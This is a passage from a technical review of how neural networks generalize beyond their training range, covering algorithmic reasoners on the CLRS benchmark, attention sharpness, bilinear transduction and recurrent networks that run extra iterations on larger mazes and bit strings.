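| Breadth-first search | 99% | 100% |
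| Shortest paths in graphs without cycles | 96% | 100% |
| Minimum of a list | 95% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | 94% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | 91% | 99% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 36% | 84% |
| Heapsort | 33% | 100% |
| Strongly connected components | 29% | 90% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 27% | 96% |
| Quickselect | 0.5% | 87% |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | 0.03% | 99% |

Breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and the search for a minimum all work by taking a minimum or maximum over neighbours, an operation built into these networks. Veličković and colleagues noticed in 2022 that networks tended to do best on algorithms whose number of recorded steps grows slowly with the size of the input. The networks did badly on long sequences of steps, as in depth-first search, and on recursion, as in quicksort and quickselect, which finds the number at a given rank in a list.

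Results on the unreliable algorithms also vary most between training runs that differ only in random seed. The margins Ibarz and colleagues give for single algorithms match standard errors of an average over ten runs, so the standard deviation between individual runs is about 3.2 times as large. For Triplet-GMPNN, this standard deviation is 0.1 points on breadth-first search, 0.6 on Bellman-Ford and 2 on Dijkstra's algorithm, but 16 on naïve string matching, 17 on bubble sort and 18 on heapsort. With a standard deviation of 18 points, an average over three runs still has a standard error of about 10.

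FloydNet, trained on the fixed set, averaged 89.7% on bubble sort over three runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4. Since no run can exceed 100%, two runs must have been nearly perfect and the third must have scored about 70%. All three had scored 100% at the training size.

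## Finding why algorithmic reasoners fail on larger inputs and repairing them

Researchers can't tell from perfect scores on short lists why one FloydNet run on bubble sort did much worse than the others on long lists. To find the cause of such a failure, they change one thing about the inputs or the network at a time. They have traced failures to the shape of larger graphs, the size of the numbers inside the network, the way attention works, the memory the network carries between steps, and shortcuts that bypass the algorithm.

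### More neighbours than in training

A node's neighbourhood can be quite different in a large graph than in a small one. The CLRS benchmark usually joins each pair of nodes with probability ½, so a node has 7.5 neighbours on average in a graph of 16 nodes and 31.5 in a graph of 64. A node in the smaller graph can have at most 15 neighbours, while only about one node in 50,000 in the larger graph has 15 or fewer.

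*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) proves that a GNN can be perfect on small graphs and still wrong on large ones. The paper describes each node by its d-pattern, which contains all the information about the node that a GNN with d rounds can use. If all nodes start with the same features, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern adds the degrees of its neighbours. A GNN with d rounds must give the same output for all nodes with the same d-pattern, but a slightly deeper one can give any output for each pattern separately. Training therefore constrains the outputs only for patterns that occur in the training graphs. If every large graph contains a node with a d-pattern absent from the small graphs, and a GNN of depth d can solve the task, then some GNN with at most three more layers is perfect on the small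 graphs and wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on all the large ones.

Counting edges is a simple example. A correct network adds up the degrees of all the nodes and halves the total. Another network could do the same for degrees up to 15 but treat any higher degree as zero. Both networks give the same output on every graph with up to 16 nodes. On a complete graph of 17 nodes, which has 136 edges, the second network outputs 0.

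The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent will find such a solution. For edge counting, Yehudai and colleagues show that a one-layer GNN trained on graphs with too little variety almost surely learns a solution that fails at other sizes. If all the training graphs were rings, for example, counting nodes would fit just as well as counting edges. In their experiments with synthetic graphs, GNNs did worse on large graphs when the patterns differed more from those in the small ones.

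Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, object that this analysis is of little use for algorithms, because an algorithm may run for so many steps that the relevant neighbourhood of a node is the whole graph. They therefore used regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same degree, to test the effects of size and degree separately. They trained GNNs without hints on 100,000 graphs of degree 4 and tested them on graphs with twice as many nodes, twice the degree, or both. The table gives the share of test graphs on which the prediction for every node was correct.

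| Algorithm | Twice the nodes | Twice the degree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | 87.5% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| Topological sort | 52.0% | 81.0% | 54.1% |
| Depth-first search | 3.7% | 81.6% | 0.1% |
| Prim (minimum spanning tree) | 53.2% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Algorithmic reasoners fail on depth-first search mostly because of graph size, and on Prim's algorithm mostly because of node degree. Denser training graphs might therefore help with Prim's algorithm but would do little for depth-first search.

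A practitioner can check for this cause without labels for large graphs by comparing the degrees in the training graphs with those in the graphs where the network will be used. If the two ranges barely overlap, a perfect score on small graphs is weak evidence that the network will work on large ones. Unlabelled large graphs can also help repair the network. Yehudai and colleagues added a training task in which the network learns to describe the d-patterns of both small and large graphs, which raised accuracy on large real graphs by 4% on average.

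A test set of large graphs can still miss the failure if the graphs are too alike. A bridge is an edge whose removal cuts a graph in two. Mahdavi and colleagues' best network scored over 98% at finding bridges in the benchmark's larger graphs, but most of those bridges were on chains hanging off the main part of the graph. They then built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each consisting of two dense clusters. In the first graph of each pair, a single edge joined the clusters. The second graph had a second edge between them, so the original edge was no longer a bridge. The network classified the original edge correctly in both graphs for only 7 pairs, while random guessing would have done so for about 250.

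### Distances outside the range seen in training

*Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković, 2023) studied a network that had learned Bellman-Ford on graphs with about half of all possible edges. When the network was tested on graphs with a quarter of the possible edges, its accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Shortest paths are longer in sparser graphs, and the average distance rose from 0.15 to 1.1.

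To test whether the distances caused the drop in accuracy, they scaled down all the edge weights in the sparser graphs, which shortens the routes without changing which ones are shortest. Accuracy returned to its earlier level, although the graphs were as sparse as before. Errors also became steadily more common as the network's predicted distances rose from 0.75 to 1.5, and above 1.5 every prediction was wrong.

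The researchers had removed all the ReLU units from this network's processor, leaving the maximum over neighbours as its only nonlinearity. The learned steps were therefore linear, as linear algorithmic alignment requires, but training hadn't found the right linear function.

The scaling test works for any problem where rescaling the input shouldn't change the answer. It doesn't require the correct answers, because a user can check whether rescaling changes the predicted routes.

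Position labels can cause a similar failure even when they stay within the training range. The benchmark labels the nodes of a graph with evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that performed depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs and gave it 16-node pieces of 64-node graphs, in which the labels were all between 0 and 0.25. It failed, even though the pieces were otherwise like the training graphs. Using random labels for half of the training graphs raised the score on matrix-chain ordering, a dynamic programming problem, from 81% to 92%, but raised the score on depth-first search only from 25% to 32%.

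Mirjanić and colleagues tried to repair the network by multiplying its internal values by 0.9 after every step (decay) to keep them in range. They also replaced the maximum with a soft version, because the network often chose wrongly between two routes of similar length. With a Triplet-GMPNN processor, the best score came from one of the three modified versions (decay, soft maximum or both) on 19 of the benchmark's 30 algorithms. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because one of the three would have beaten the original on 22 or 23 algorithms by chance if the changes had made no difference. Decay alone lowered the score on Bellman-Ford from 99% to 85%, with very large differences between runs.

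### Attention that spreads out

Many networks combine items using softmax attention instead of a maximum. The network gives each item k a score e(k), and the item's weight in the average is

exp( e(k)/θ ) / sum over all items j of exp( e(j)/θ ).

The temperature θ is a positive number, and lower temperatures concentrate the weight on the highest scores. If θ is 1 and the right item scores 5 points more than each of the others, its weight among n items is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1). This weight is 0.91 for 16 items but only 0.13 for 1,024 items, even though the gap is still 5. Keeping it at 0.91 for 1,024 items would take a gap of about 9.2, and in general the gap has to grow with the logarithm of n.

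Training can't remove this limit. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if all the scores lie within δ of each other, no item's weight can exceed exp(δ/θ)/n. When a transformer's inputs come from a finite vocabulary, its scores stay within fixed bounds however long the input is. Every attention head (a unit that computes one set of these weights) must therefore eventually spread its weight across many items as the input grows.

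When this happens depends on δ. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, δ averaged 5.7 across heads on a file of about 4,000 tokens, with a maximum of 14.8. By the softmax formula, a head with the average spread can give one token at most 7% of the weight when it attends to the whole file, while a head with the largest spread can still give one token more than 99%.

To isolate the effect, Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. They then kept doubling the set size without changing how the values were distributed. The attention weights were sharp at the training size but became closer to equal across all items as the sets grew.

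Veličković and colleagues propose adjusting the temperature to each input. They warn that setting it to zero after training, so that only the highest-scoring item counts, can lower accuracy. A head can only become sharp through large parameters, which encourage overfitting, and the highest-scoring item is sometimes the wrong one.

Zero temperature is still useful for diagnosis. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), Mohsenvand trained a network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, using soft weights. It was right on only 42% of sets with 4,096 items, but at zero temperature the same network was right on at least 99.96%. The network had learned the right comparisons, so the errors came from averaging with soft weights.

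If accuracy doesn't recover at zero temperature, the scores themselves are wrong. Other softmax networks in the same study had errors of a few thousandths of the range of values. For values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the two largest of 16 are about 0.06 apart on average, so such errors rarely matter, but the two largest of 4,096 are only about 0.0002 apart, which is smaller than those errors.

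### Declaring nodes reached too early

A network can fit all its hints and still fail on larger inputs. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained networks on breadth-first search, with the set of nodes reached so far as the hint. Each node also had an input for its degree and a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network carried from step to step. The 6,000 training graphs had at most 16 nodes each.

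The hardest test graphs were chains of 64 dense clusters, with 1,024 nodes in total, where the search takes 77 steps on average. Of 23 networks that differed only in random seed, 6 failed on these chains. All 6 had reproduced every hint on every training graph. They worked correctly for a while and then marked nodes as reached before the search got to them, which the researchers call a premature flood. One network was exact until step 16 and had marked every node as reached by step 17.

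The training graphs were too shallow to rule this out. The search takes at most five steps in 99% of them, and almost all later hints mark every node as reached. A hidden state that slowly drifts toward "reached" fits these hints perfectly.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi located the fault by changing the trained networks at test time. When they set the hidden state to zero every four steps but kept the record of reached nodes, five of the six networks recovered, and the sixth flooded by step 5. When they fixed the degree input at a typical value, all six became exact on every test set. Higher values made flooding start earlier. In one network, it started after 48 steps with the input set to about 13 neighbours and after 2 steps with it set to 24.

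The hidden state might have been counting steps and triggering the flood after a certain number. To test this, the researchers ran the networks with a typical degree input for some steps before switching to the true one. These steps would not delay the flood if the state was counting, but would delay it by their full number if the state drifted only under high inputs. By a criterion fixed in advance, three networks matched the drift explanation, three were in between and none matched the counting explanation.

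Mahdavi and colleagues found that a change in node degree didn't harm breadth-first search, but their graphs were only a few steps deep. The failure here occurred only in graphs that were both dense and deep. None of the networks flooded even in mazes more than 400 steps deep, where nodes have about two neighbours.

The GNNs supplied with the SALSA-CLRS benchmark have no degree input, but some flood too. Among networks that fitted 16-node graphs well, 3 of 7 with one design and 1 of 10 with another flooded on the dense chains. These networks also flooded in the mazes, starting at nearly the same step, so the cause must be different, but the researchers didn't identify it.

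Three repairs worked fully for the main design: fixing the degree input, removing it, or adding 200 dense graphs to the training set. Blocking gradients between steps, so that each step learns only from its own hint, gave no floods in 23 runs, compared with 6 in 23 without blocking, but the difference isn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Blocking also didn't prevent floods in a version that summed over neighbours instead of averaging.

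The study covers only one algorithm, but its checks are easy to apply to others. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend comparing the range of every input and every sum over neighbours with its range in training. They also recommend testing on graphs that are both deep and dense, and recording how far from the source the search stays correct.

### Sorting without insertion sort

A network can also give the right answer without using its hints. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) trained the CLRS benchmark's standard network on insertion sort. The network's error on the answers fell quickly, while its error on the hints hardly moved.

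They then applied the decoder for the final answer after each intermediate step, using 64 lists of 16 numbers. After four steps, the decoder already produced a fully sorted list in 32 cases. Real insertion sort finished none of these lists before step 14, so the network was evidently computing the answer in some other way.

This test doesn't reveal what the other method is, and the decoder is meant to be used only after the last step. The lists were also the same length as those in training, so the result doesn't show that the shortcut causes failures on longer lists. A different sorting method could in principle extrapolate just as well, but the hints can't help the network learn a rule that works at any length if the network doesn't use them. Signs of such a shortcut are low accuracy on the hints despite good answers, and answers that are ready well before the algorithm would have finished.

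### Rounding the state after every step

Ordinary programs avoid most of these failures because their internal states are exact. In breadth-first search, a node has either been reached or not, and this is just as certain after a thousand steps. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built a network whose internal states are also exact.

After each step, the network rounds the features of every node and edge to one of a small, fixed set of states, so its memory can't drift. Each attention head picks a single neighbour, so its weights can't spread out over a larger graph, and it passes on one message however many neighbours a node has.

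Edge weights and distances stay outside the learned features. The network uses them only to identify which available edge has the smallest or largest number, which lets it choose between neighbours in equally important states. A separate module can keep a number, increase it by one, or pass it along an edge and add it to others. In Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, the network selects which distance and edge weight to add, and the module adds them with ordinary arithmetic, so a distance of 1,000 is no harder to handle than a distance of 1.

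During training, the network receives the correct state at every step and learns to predict the next one. This harms ordinary reasoners because the states they produce at test time differ slightly from the correct ones, but in this network a correctly predicted state is identical to the one used in training.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their network on graphs with at most 16 nodes and tested it on graphs with up to 1,600, using six problems that included breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest paths and minimum spanning trees. Averaged over five runs, it got 100% of both nodes and whole graphs right on every problem and at every size. On breadth-first search at 1,600 nodes, a pointer graph network got 98.5% of the nodes right but no whole graphs. Without the rounding, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network did no better than such baselines.

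The design also allows the networks to be checked without test graphs. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the message it receives, and there are finitely many of each. With five possible states and five possible messages, there are 25 cases to check, whatever the size of the graph. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked every transition of their trained networks and also checked that the attention chose neighbours as intended. This guarantees that the networks follow the algorithm on graphs of any size.

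Training this design requires the correct state at every step, in a form that suits a small set of states, so whoever supplies those states must already have the algorithm. The design also limits what the network can compute, since a node that receives information from only one neighbour at a time can't average over all its neighbours in one step. The researchers also gave the network the number of steps to run, as the CLRS benchmark does.

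Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the method to insertion sort and showed that it can need a lot of guidance. They arranged the list as a chain, defined six states for the roles that a number can have, and supplied the result of every comparison between neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of 16, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. The part of the network that had to recognize when a number had reached its place had its own training labels. Without them, the network didn't sort any list correctly, even at the training length, although it still had labels for all the states and values.

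### Doing without the intermediate steps

New problems may have no known algorithm to provide hints, but training without hints doesn't necessarily hurt ordinary reasoners. Mahdavi and colleagues trained three standard designs with and without hints, and all three had higher average scores without them. For the message-passing network, leaving out the hints improved the result on 22 of the 30 algorithms.

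The discrete network depends on hints much more. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried to train it on breadth-first search from the final answers alone, but never got a perfect score even on validation data. Their best networks used the available states to label nodes by distance from the source. With k states, such a network works up to about distance k and then fails, so this method can't extrapolate. Breadth-first search needs only two states for nodes and two for edges. The researchers suggest looking for networks that fit varied data perfectly with as few states as possible, because such networks would have too few states to label nodes by distance.

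Mohsenvand's cold attention network learns some algorithms exactly from answers alone. Like FloydNet, it updates pairs of items through every possible third item, which takes cubic computation per step. It counts how many third items pass certain learned tests, then keeps only which counts are larger and which are equal. It rebuilds its state at every step from the input and these yes/no results, so it carries no continuous values that could drift.

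A more general version, which keeps some continuous values, slightly exceeded FloydNet's average on the CLRS benchmark. The strict version was right on every test input for 9 of the 12 tasks where only the order of the input numbers matters, and on every depth-first search test graph with 64, 96 and 128 nodes. These results come from a single-author preprint, and no one has independently replicated them yet.

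Cold attention replaces the hints with other assumptions, since its designer builds in the counting and comparing. It can therefore still fail when an algorithm needs something else. For example, it can't store a count, which it would need to do for string matching.

Missing training cases are easier to repair. On strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another), Mohsenvand found that small random graphs rarely contained the cases that mattered. He changed small graphs one edge at a time, compared the outputs of several saved versions of the network, and added the graphs on which they disagreed to the training set. This raised the score from 90.0% to 97.1% and required no new labels except answers for small graphs.

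## Judging whether a problem has the low-rank structure that transduction needs

Transduction predicts a new case from a known one, called the anchor, and the difference between the two. Netanyahu and colleagues do this with a bilinear predictor, which computes one learned list of numbers from the anchor and another from the difference, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The number of entries in each list is the predictor's rank.

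They prove a bound on this predictor's error up to one training width past the edge of the training range. The bound holds if the anchor and the difference each resemble ones seen in training, even if the two never occurred together, and if the target function has low rank (it is a sum of only a few such products) with no nearly redundant terms.

These conditions are hard to verify for a real problem, but experiments where researchers know the answers outside the training range give some idea of when they hold.

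### Robot tasks with ready-made coordinates

Netanyahu and colleagues tried five kinds of task. In one, a network predicts where to grasp bottles, mugs and teapots from 3D scans, and the test objects have orientations, positions and sizes outside the training range. In the other four, a simulated robot imitates an expert reaching for a target, pushing an object to a target, moving a ball to a target with a jointed hand, or hitting a ball with a slider so that it rolls to a fixed spot. In the slider task, the ball's mass is 60–130 in training and 5–15 in the test. In the other robot tasks, the test targets are in a new region.

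The table gives average errors outside the training range across various training settings. The "plain comparison" is an ordinary network that receives the anchor and the difference but isn't required to multiply features of one by features of the other.

| Task | Linear model | Plain network | Plain comparison | Bilinear predictor | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping, all objects | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 | – |
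| Reaching | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Pushing | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Slider | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 | 0.105 |
| Hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 | 0.035 |

On the pushing task, the plain comparison reduced the error from 0.258 to 0.159, and the bilinear predictor reduced it to 0.020. Most of the gain therefore came from the product form rather than from comparing cases.

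On reaching, a linear model did just as well. A linear function has low rank, because its value at the new input is the sum of one term for the anchor and one for the difference. But if the target is linear, a user can assume that directly and doesn't need anchors.

The tests used targets whose differences from the training targets were similar to differences already seen in training. Pushing targets lay between 0 and 0.3 along one axis in training and between −0.3 and 0 in the test, and the other test ranges also extended no more than one training width beyond the training range. Nobody measured the rank of these tasks, so the low errors are the only evidence that it is low. That evidence is weakest for the hand, whose error was still four times the expert's.

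Tests on simple curves suggest that low rank isn't sufficient. The bilinear predictor extended periodic functions well, even one that grew with each period, but did much worse on a polynomial, even though polynomials have low rank. With anchor a and difference d, a polynomial of degree n is a sum of at most n + 1 products. For example, (a + d)² = a² + 2ad + d² has three. The predictor probably did worse because powers such as x⁶ and x⁸ look much alike on a short range, and the theorem's bound grows very quickly as the products become harder to tell apart.

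### Materials with extreme properties

People who screen materials databases often look for extremes, such as the stiffest compound. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) applied bilinear transduction to 12 prediction tasks for solids and 4 for molecules. For each task, they held out the 5% of samples with the highest values and trained on lower ones.

The bilinear predictor had the lowest average error of four methods on 10 of the 12 tasks for solids and on all 4 for molecules, but on four of those ten its lead was no larger than its standard error. The gains were clearer when the task was to pick out the best candidates. The score for this task was the share of a model's top picks that belonged at the top, with extra weight given to wrongly picked ordinary materials because ordinary materials are so common in practice. For bulk modulus (resistance to compression) in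 one large database, the bilinear predictor scored 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the best alternative. For molecules, the score improved on only one of the four tasks.

The theorem may not apply here, because the outputs were out of range but the inputs may not have been. A compound with a record stiffness can have ordinary chemical descriptors. If so, the input is inside the training support, and the theorem doesn't explain why transduction should do better than an ordinary network. The differences may also have been unfamiliar, because the method always uses the anchor whose difference from the target is closest to those seen in training, even if it isn't very close. It probably helped that the anchor always had a lower value than the target in training, so the network was trained only to predict increases.

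### Subtracting camera images

Coordinates and chemical descriptors are easy to subtract, but a robot that works from camera images has to find a useful representation first. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) passes each image through a network pretrained on other data and subtracts the resulting vectors. A task may also have several good solutions, and averaging them could give a bad one. The bilinear predictor therefore outputs a velocity field, which gradually turns random noise into one of the possible actions.

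They tested five simulated manipulation tasks in seven settings, with 100 unseen starting conditions and targets per setting and three training runs. The last column comes from two tasks on a real robot, placing a mug on a plate and inserting a pipette into a test tube, with one training run per method.

| Method | Simulation, exact positions | Simulation, images | Real robot, images |
|---|---|---|---|
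| Bilinear flow | 96% | 79% | 50% |
| Original bilinear method | 86% | 58% | 39% |
| Flow without anchors | 43% | 30% | 18% |

In simulation, the original method lost 28 points when images replaced exact positions, even though it used the same pretrained features as the new method. In a separate comparison, success with unseen targets was 76% with pretrained features and 45% when the image network was trained together with the rest of the model.

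The simulated targets again stayed within one training width. Jung and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for their method, assuming that the velocity field has the product form and that the image features keep everything the expert's choice depends on. They didn't test either assumption directly. Success was similar at every rank they tried, so we can conclude only that the smallest of those ranks was enough.

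They did find two warning signs that need no labels from outside the range. First, versions of the network with a higher loss on held-out training data tended to have higher errors on unseen targets, though this loss was not a consistent guide for the flow without anchors. Second, within a single trained network, errors tended to be larger where the difference from the anchor was unlike the differences seen in training.

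Neither the study by Segal and colleagues nor the one by Jung and colleagues is a fully independent replication. Netanyahu also co-wrote the first, and Abhishek Gupta, who shared first authorship of the 2023 paper, co-wrote the second.

### Whole tasks as anchors

An anchor can also be a whole task instead of a single input. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) introduces a method for this called the Relational Task Extrapolator (RTE). A task here is a function, such as one particular quadratic. Given a few worked examples from a new task, RTE looks for a training task to use as the anchor and a transformation that together explain the examples, for instance a known quadratic and an increase in its curvature. A network called the operator then takes the anchor task's output at a new input and applies the transformation to predict the new task's output. The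 operator learns to do this from pairs of training tasks.

The last column of the table shows what happened when the researchers supplied the correct anchor and transformation.

| New task | Measure | Without anchors | RTE | Correct anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratics with x² coefficients of 2.5–3.5, after 0.5–2.5 | Squared error | 120,000 | 733 | 1,140 |
| Sine waves on a steeper trend | Squared error | 0.28 | 0.051 | 0.055 |
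| Polynomials of degree 9, after degrees up to 8 | Squared error | 0.575 | 0.371 | 0.050 |
| New compositions of numerical functions | Squared error | 0.389 | 0.287 | 0.112 |
| Parity of 6 bits, after 2 to 5 | Accuracy | 52.9% | 66.1% | 100% |
| New compositions of string functions | Accuracy | 30.2% | 45.3% | 76.0% |

The theorem's structural assumption holds for quadratics, because the new curve is the anchor curve plus a term that depends only on the change in coefficients. However, the learned transformation seems to have contributed little. In a follow-up test, the error was 1,097 with the transformation and 1,159 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the improvement came from having a known curve to start from, since even a randomly chosen anchor gave an error of 1,323, compared with 105,000 for a network without anchors. The operator also sees the worked examples,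 so it can probably estimate the change in coefficients from them.

The advantage also shrinks with distance. Ousherovitch and Wang reached more distant quadratics by applying the operator several times. RTE's error was about 160 times smaller than the ordinary network's in the nearest test region, but less than three times smaller after three steps. For exponential functions, it was 16% smaller after four steps.

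Training may not cover the transformation needed for polynomials of degree 9. The paper treats "add the next term" as covered, but the operator never added an x⁹ term in training, and it receives only the new coefficient as a description of the transformation. The same coefficient therefore stands for a different curve in the test than it did in training.

In the parity task, the model must determine whether a hidden subset drawn from eight bits contains an odd number of 1s. If we write the two answers as +1 and −1, the parity of six bits is the parity of five of them multiplied by the sixth, so a single product is enough. Training covered every subset of five bits and each bit individually. All the assumptions hold, and with the correct anchor the language model was right every time. But this is a very easy test of the operator, because the prompt contains the anchor's answer and the extra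 bit. The model only has to combine two bits, and it saw all four combinations in training.

The string task combines pairs of 33 basic functions, such as reversing a word or removing its vowels. Training covered about 800 pairs and the test used 200 others. These problems are out-of-combination from the start, even without an anchor. The baseline scored 30.2% by writing out its reasoning and taking a majority vote over 16 attempts, while direct answers were right 19.8% of the time. Ousherovitch and Wang acknowledge that composition isn't linear and argue that it often has low rank in a suitable representation, but they don't measure this.

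RTE also adapts the theorem to whole tasks, but its operators are ordinary networks and language models, which lack the product form that the original theorem requires. In the pushing experiment above, an ordinary network with the same anchors did far worse than a bilinear one. RTE's results are therefore evidence for using known tasks as anchors, but not for the theorem's guarantee.

### Finding the right anchor

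In the parity task, the difference between 66% and 100% comes entirely from choosing the anchor. If a wrong choice gives the right answer half the time, RTE found a correct pair of subset and bit in about a third of cases.

The worked examples may not identify the anchor, so better training of the operator wouldn't solve this. The search can produce 246 different parity functions, and a wrong one agrees with a random example half the time. With five examples, an average of about eight wrong functions fit all of them. With ten, at least one wrong function still fits in about a fifth of cases.

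In the string task, choosing the functions accounted for a loss of about 31 points. Another 24 points were lost even with the right functions, so the operator was also unreliable there. For polynomials of degree 9, RTE closed about 39% of the gap between the ordinary network and the correct anchor. The follow-up experiments show that a bad anchor can be worse than none. A random anchor gave an error of 4.67, compared with 1.38 for the ordinary network and 0.73 for RTE. Errors were larger throughout these experiments, so their numbers aren't comparable with the table.

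The best anchor for a single input may not be the most similar one. To predict the bulk modulus of B₄ReU, a compound of boron, rhenium and uranium, Segal and colleagues' method used BiHoPd as the anchor, which shares no elements with it. The difference between the two was familiar because the training data included a very similar pair, BiDyPd and B₄ReTh.

When an action unfolds over time, the anchor also has to match the robot's progress through the task. The original bilinear method matches each moment of the robot's attempt to the same moment of a demonstration. Jung and colleagues observed that when a real robot fell behind the demonstration, the difference between the two drifted outside the training range and the robot often froze. In their simulations, the robot succeeded 81% of the time when it learned to choose anchors from moments at a similar stage of the task, compared with 67%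 when it matched by time and 66% when it chose anchors at random.

For polynomials, parity and compositions, the researchers also gave RTE labels during training showing which tasks were built from which others. They consider learning both these relations and the operator from scratch to be an ill-posed problem. On the string task, accuracy fell from 45.3% to 41.7% when they labelled only a quarter of the relations, and to 40.6% when they first trained the model on the basic functions and then had it infer the relations itself. Someone with a collection of solved problems may have neither the relations nor the list of basic functions.

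### Checks before relying on transduction

A user who is considering transduction for a new problem can check four things:

- Subtraction has to mean something. Take pairs of known cases with nearly the same difference and see whether their answers change in a related way. If they don't, the problem needs another representation.
- The differences must be familiar. For each new case, measure how far its difference from the anchor is from the nearest difference in training. This needs no labels, and the system can decline to answer above a chosen limit.
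- The rank must be low. Hide one end of the training range, train on the rest, and compare bilinear predictors of several ranks with a linear model and an ordinary network. Success is encouraging, but the structure could still change beyond the real edge.
- There must be a way to choose anchors. If worked examples of the new task are available, collect all the anchors and transformations that fit them and compare their predictions for the next question. If the predictions disagree, the examples don't determine the answer.

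## Extending a learned procedure to more steps

Some problems get harder only because they need more repetitions of the same step. A bigger maze takes longer to search, and adding longer numbers means adding more columns. A network that has learned the right step could solve larger problems of this kind by running for longer. This assumes that repeating the step solves the problem at every size, and that the network's version of the step stays correct in every state a longer run produces.

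### Running the same layers for longer

A network with weight sharing applies one block of layers several times, using each output as the next input, so a user can run more iterations than the network ran in training. An ordinary feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so it has no shared block to repeat.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, used three tasks to test whether a network can extend a learned procedure to more steps. In the prefix-sum task, the network takes a string of bits and outputs, for each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. The training strings had 32 bits. On 40-bit strings, recurrent networks got at most 35% right with about the same number of iterations as in training, but over 90% with more iterations. Feedforward networks with up to 528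 layers never exceeded 53%.

Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 test mazes, and over 70% with five more iterations. In the third task, finding the best move in chess puzzles, the networks trained on 600,000 puzzles with a difficulty rating below 1,385, and extra iterations helped only slightly on harder ones.

Running these networks for too long made them worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking". The original networks see the problem only once, so small errors in the internal state can build up until the state no longer describes the problem. Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, which they call recall, gives the block the original problem x at every iteration:

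new state = r( old state, x ).

The second changes the training. The network first runs for a random number of iterations, and gradients are not propagated through them. It is then trained to reach the answer from the resulting state within a further random number of iterations. This prevents the network from learning behaviour tied to a particular iteration and trains it to correct partial solutions.

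The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of iterations, for networks trained on 32-bit strings or 9×9 mazes.

| Network | 48 bits | 512 bits | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 27.2% | 0% | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 94.6% | 0% | 85.6% | 0% |
| With progress training | 97.7% | 11.3% | 86.1% | 0% |
| With recall | 99.97% | 96.2% | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| With both | 99.96% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 97.3% |

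The feedforward network could not have solved the 512-bit strings. Each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so a network with about 124 layers can carry information at most about 124 positions, while the last output bit depends on an input bit 511 positions away. The 48-bit strings are a fairer comparison. The networks without recall would also do worse in practice than the table suggests, because a user wouldn't know at which iteration to stop. With recall, accuracy stays level after it peaks, so a user can run any large number of iterations.

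To see how recall helps, the researchers ran the networks on one maze for 50 iterations and then replaced their internal state with the state from another maze. Networks with both changes still solved the original maze every time, while networks without recall never did. The networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel.

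Accuracy on chess puzzles improved much less. With both changes, it rose from 78.8% to 82.7% on somewhat harder puzzles and seemed to reach a ceiling on much harder ones. Harder puzzles use the same 64-square board as easy ones and are rated by how often people fail to solve them. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle requires.

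### What the maze networks had learned

Bansal and colleagues' network was trained on mazes with exactly one route between any two points and a start at a dead end. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) changed these features as well as the size. They confirmed that the network extrapolates to larger mazes. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. But when the start could have several open neighbours, its accuracy fell from 100% to 72% on mazes of the training size. When the mazes contained loops, accuracy dropped quickly, and running the network for longer didn't help.

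The network's errors on mazes with loops suggested that it had learned a simple method called dead-end filling. This method blocks every dead end except the start and the finish, then blocks the new dead ends this creates, and repeats until only the route is left. The rule is local and a bigger maze only needs more rounds, so a network that had learned it would extrapolate to larger mazes. But a loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it in place. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including many cases where both were wrong.

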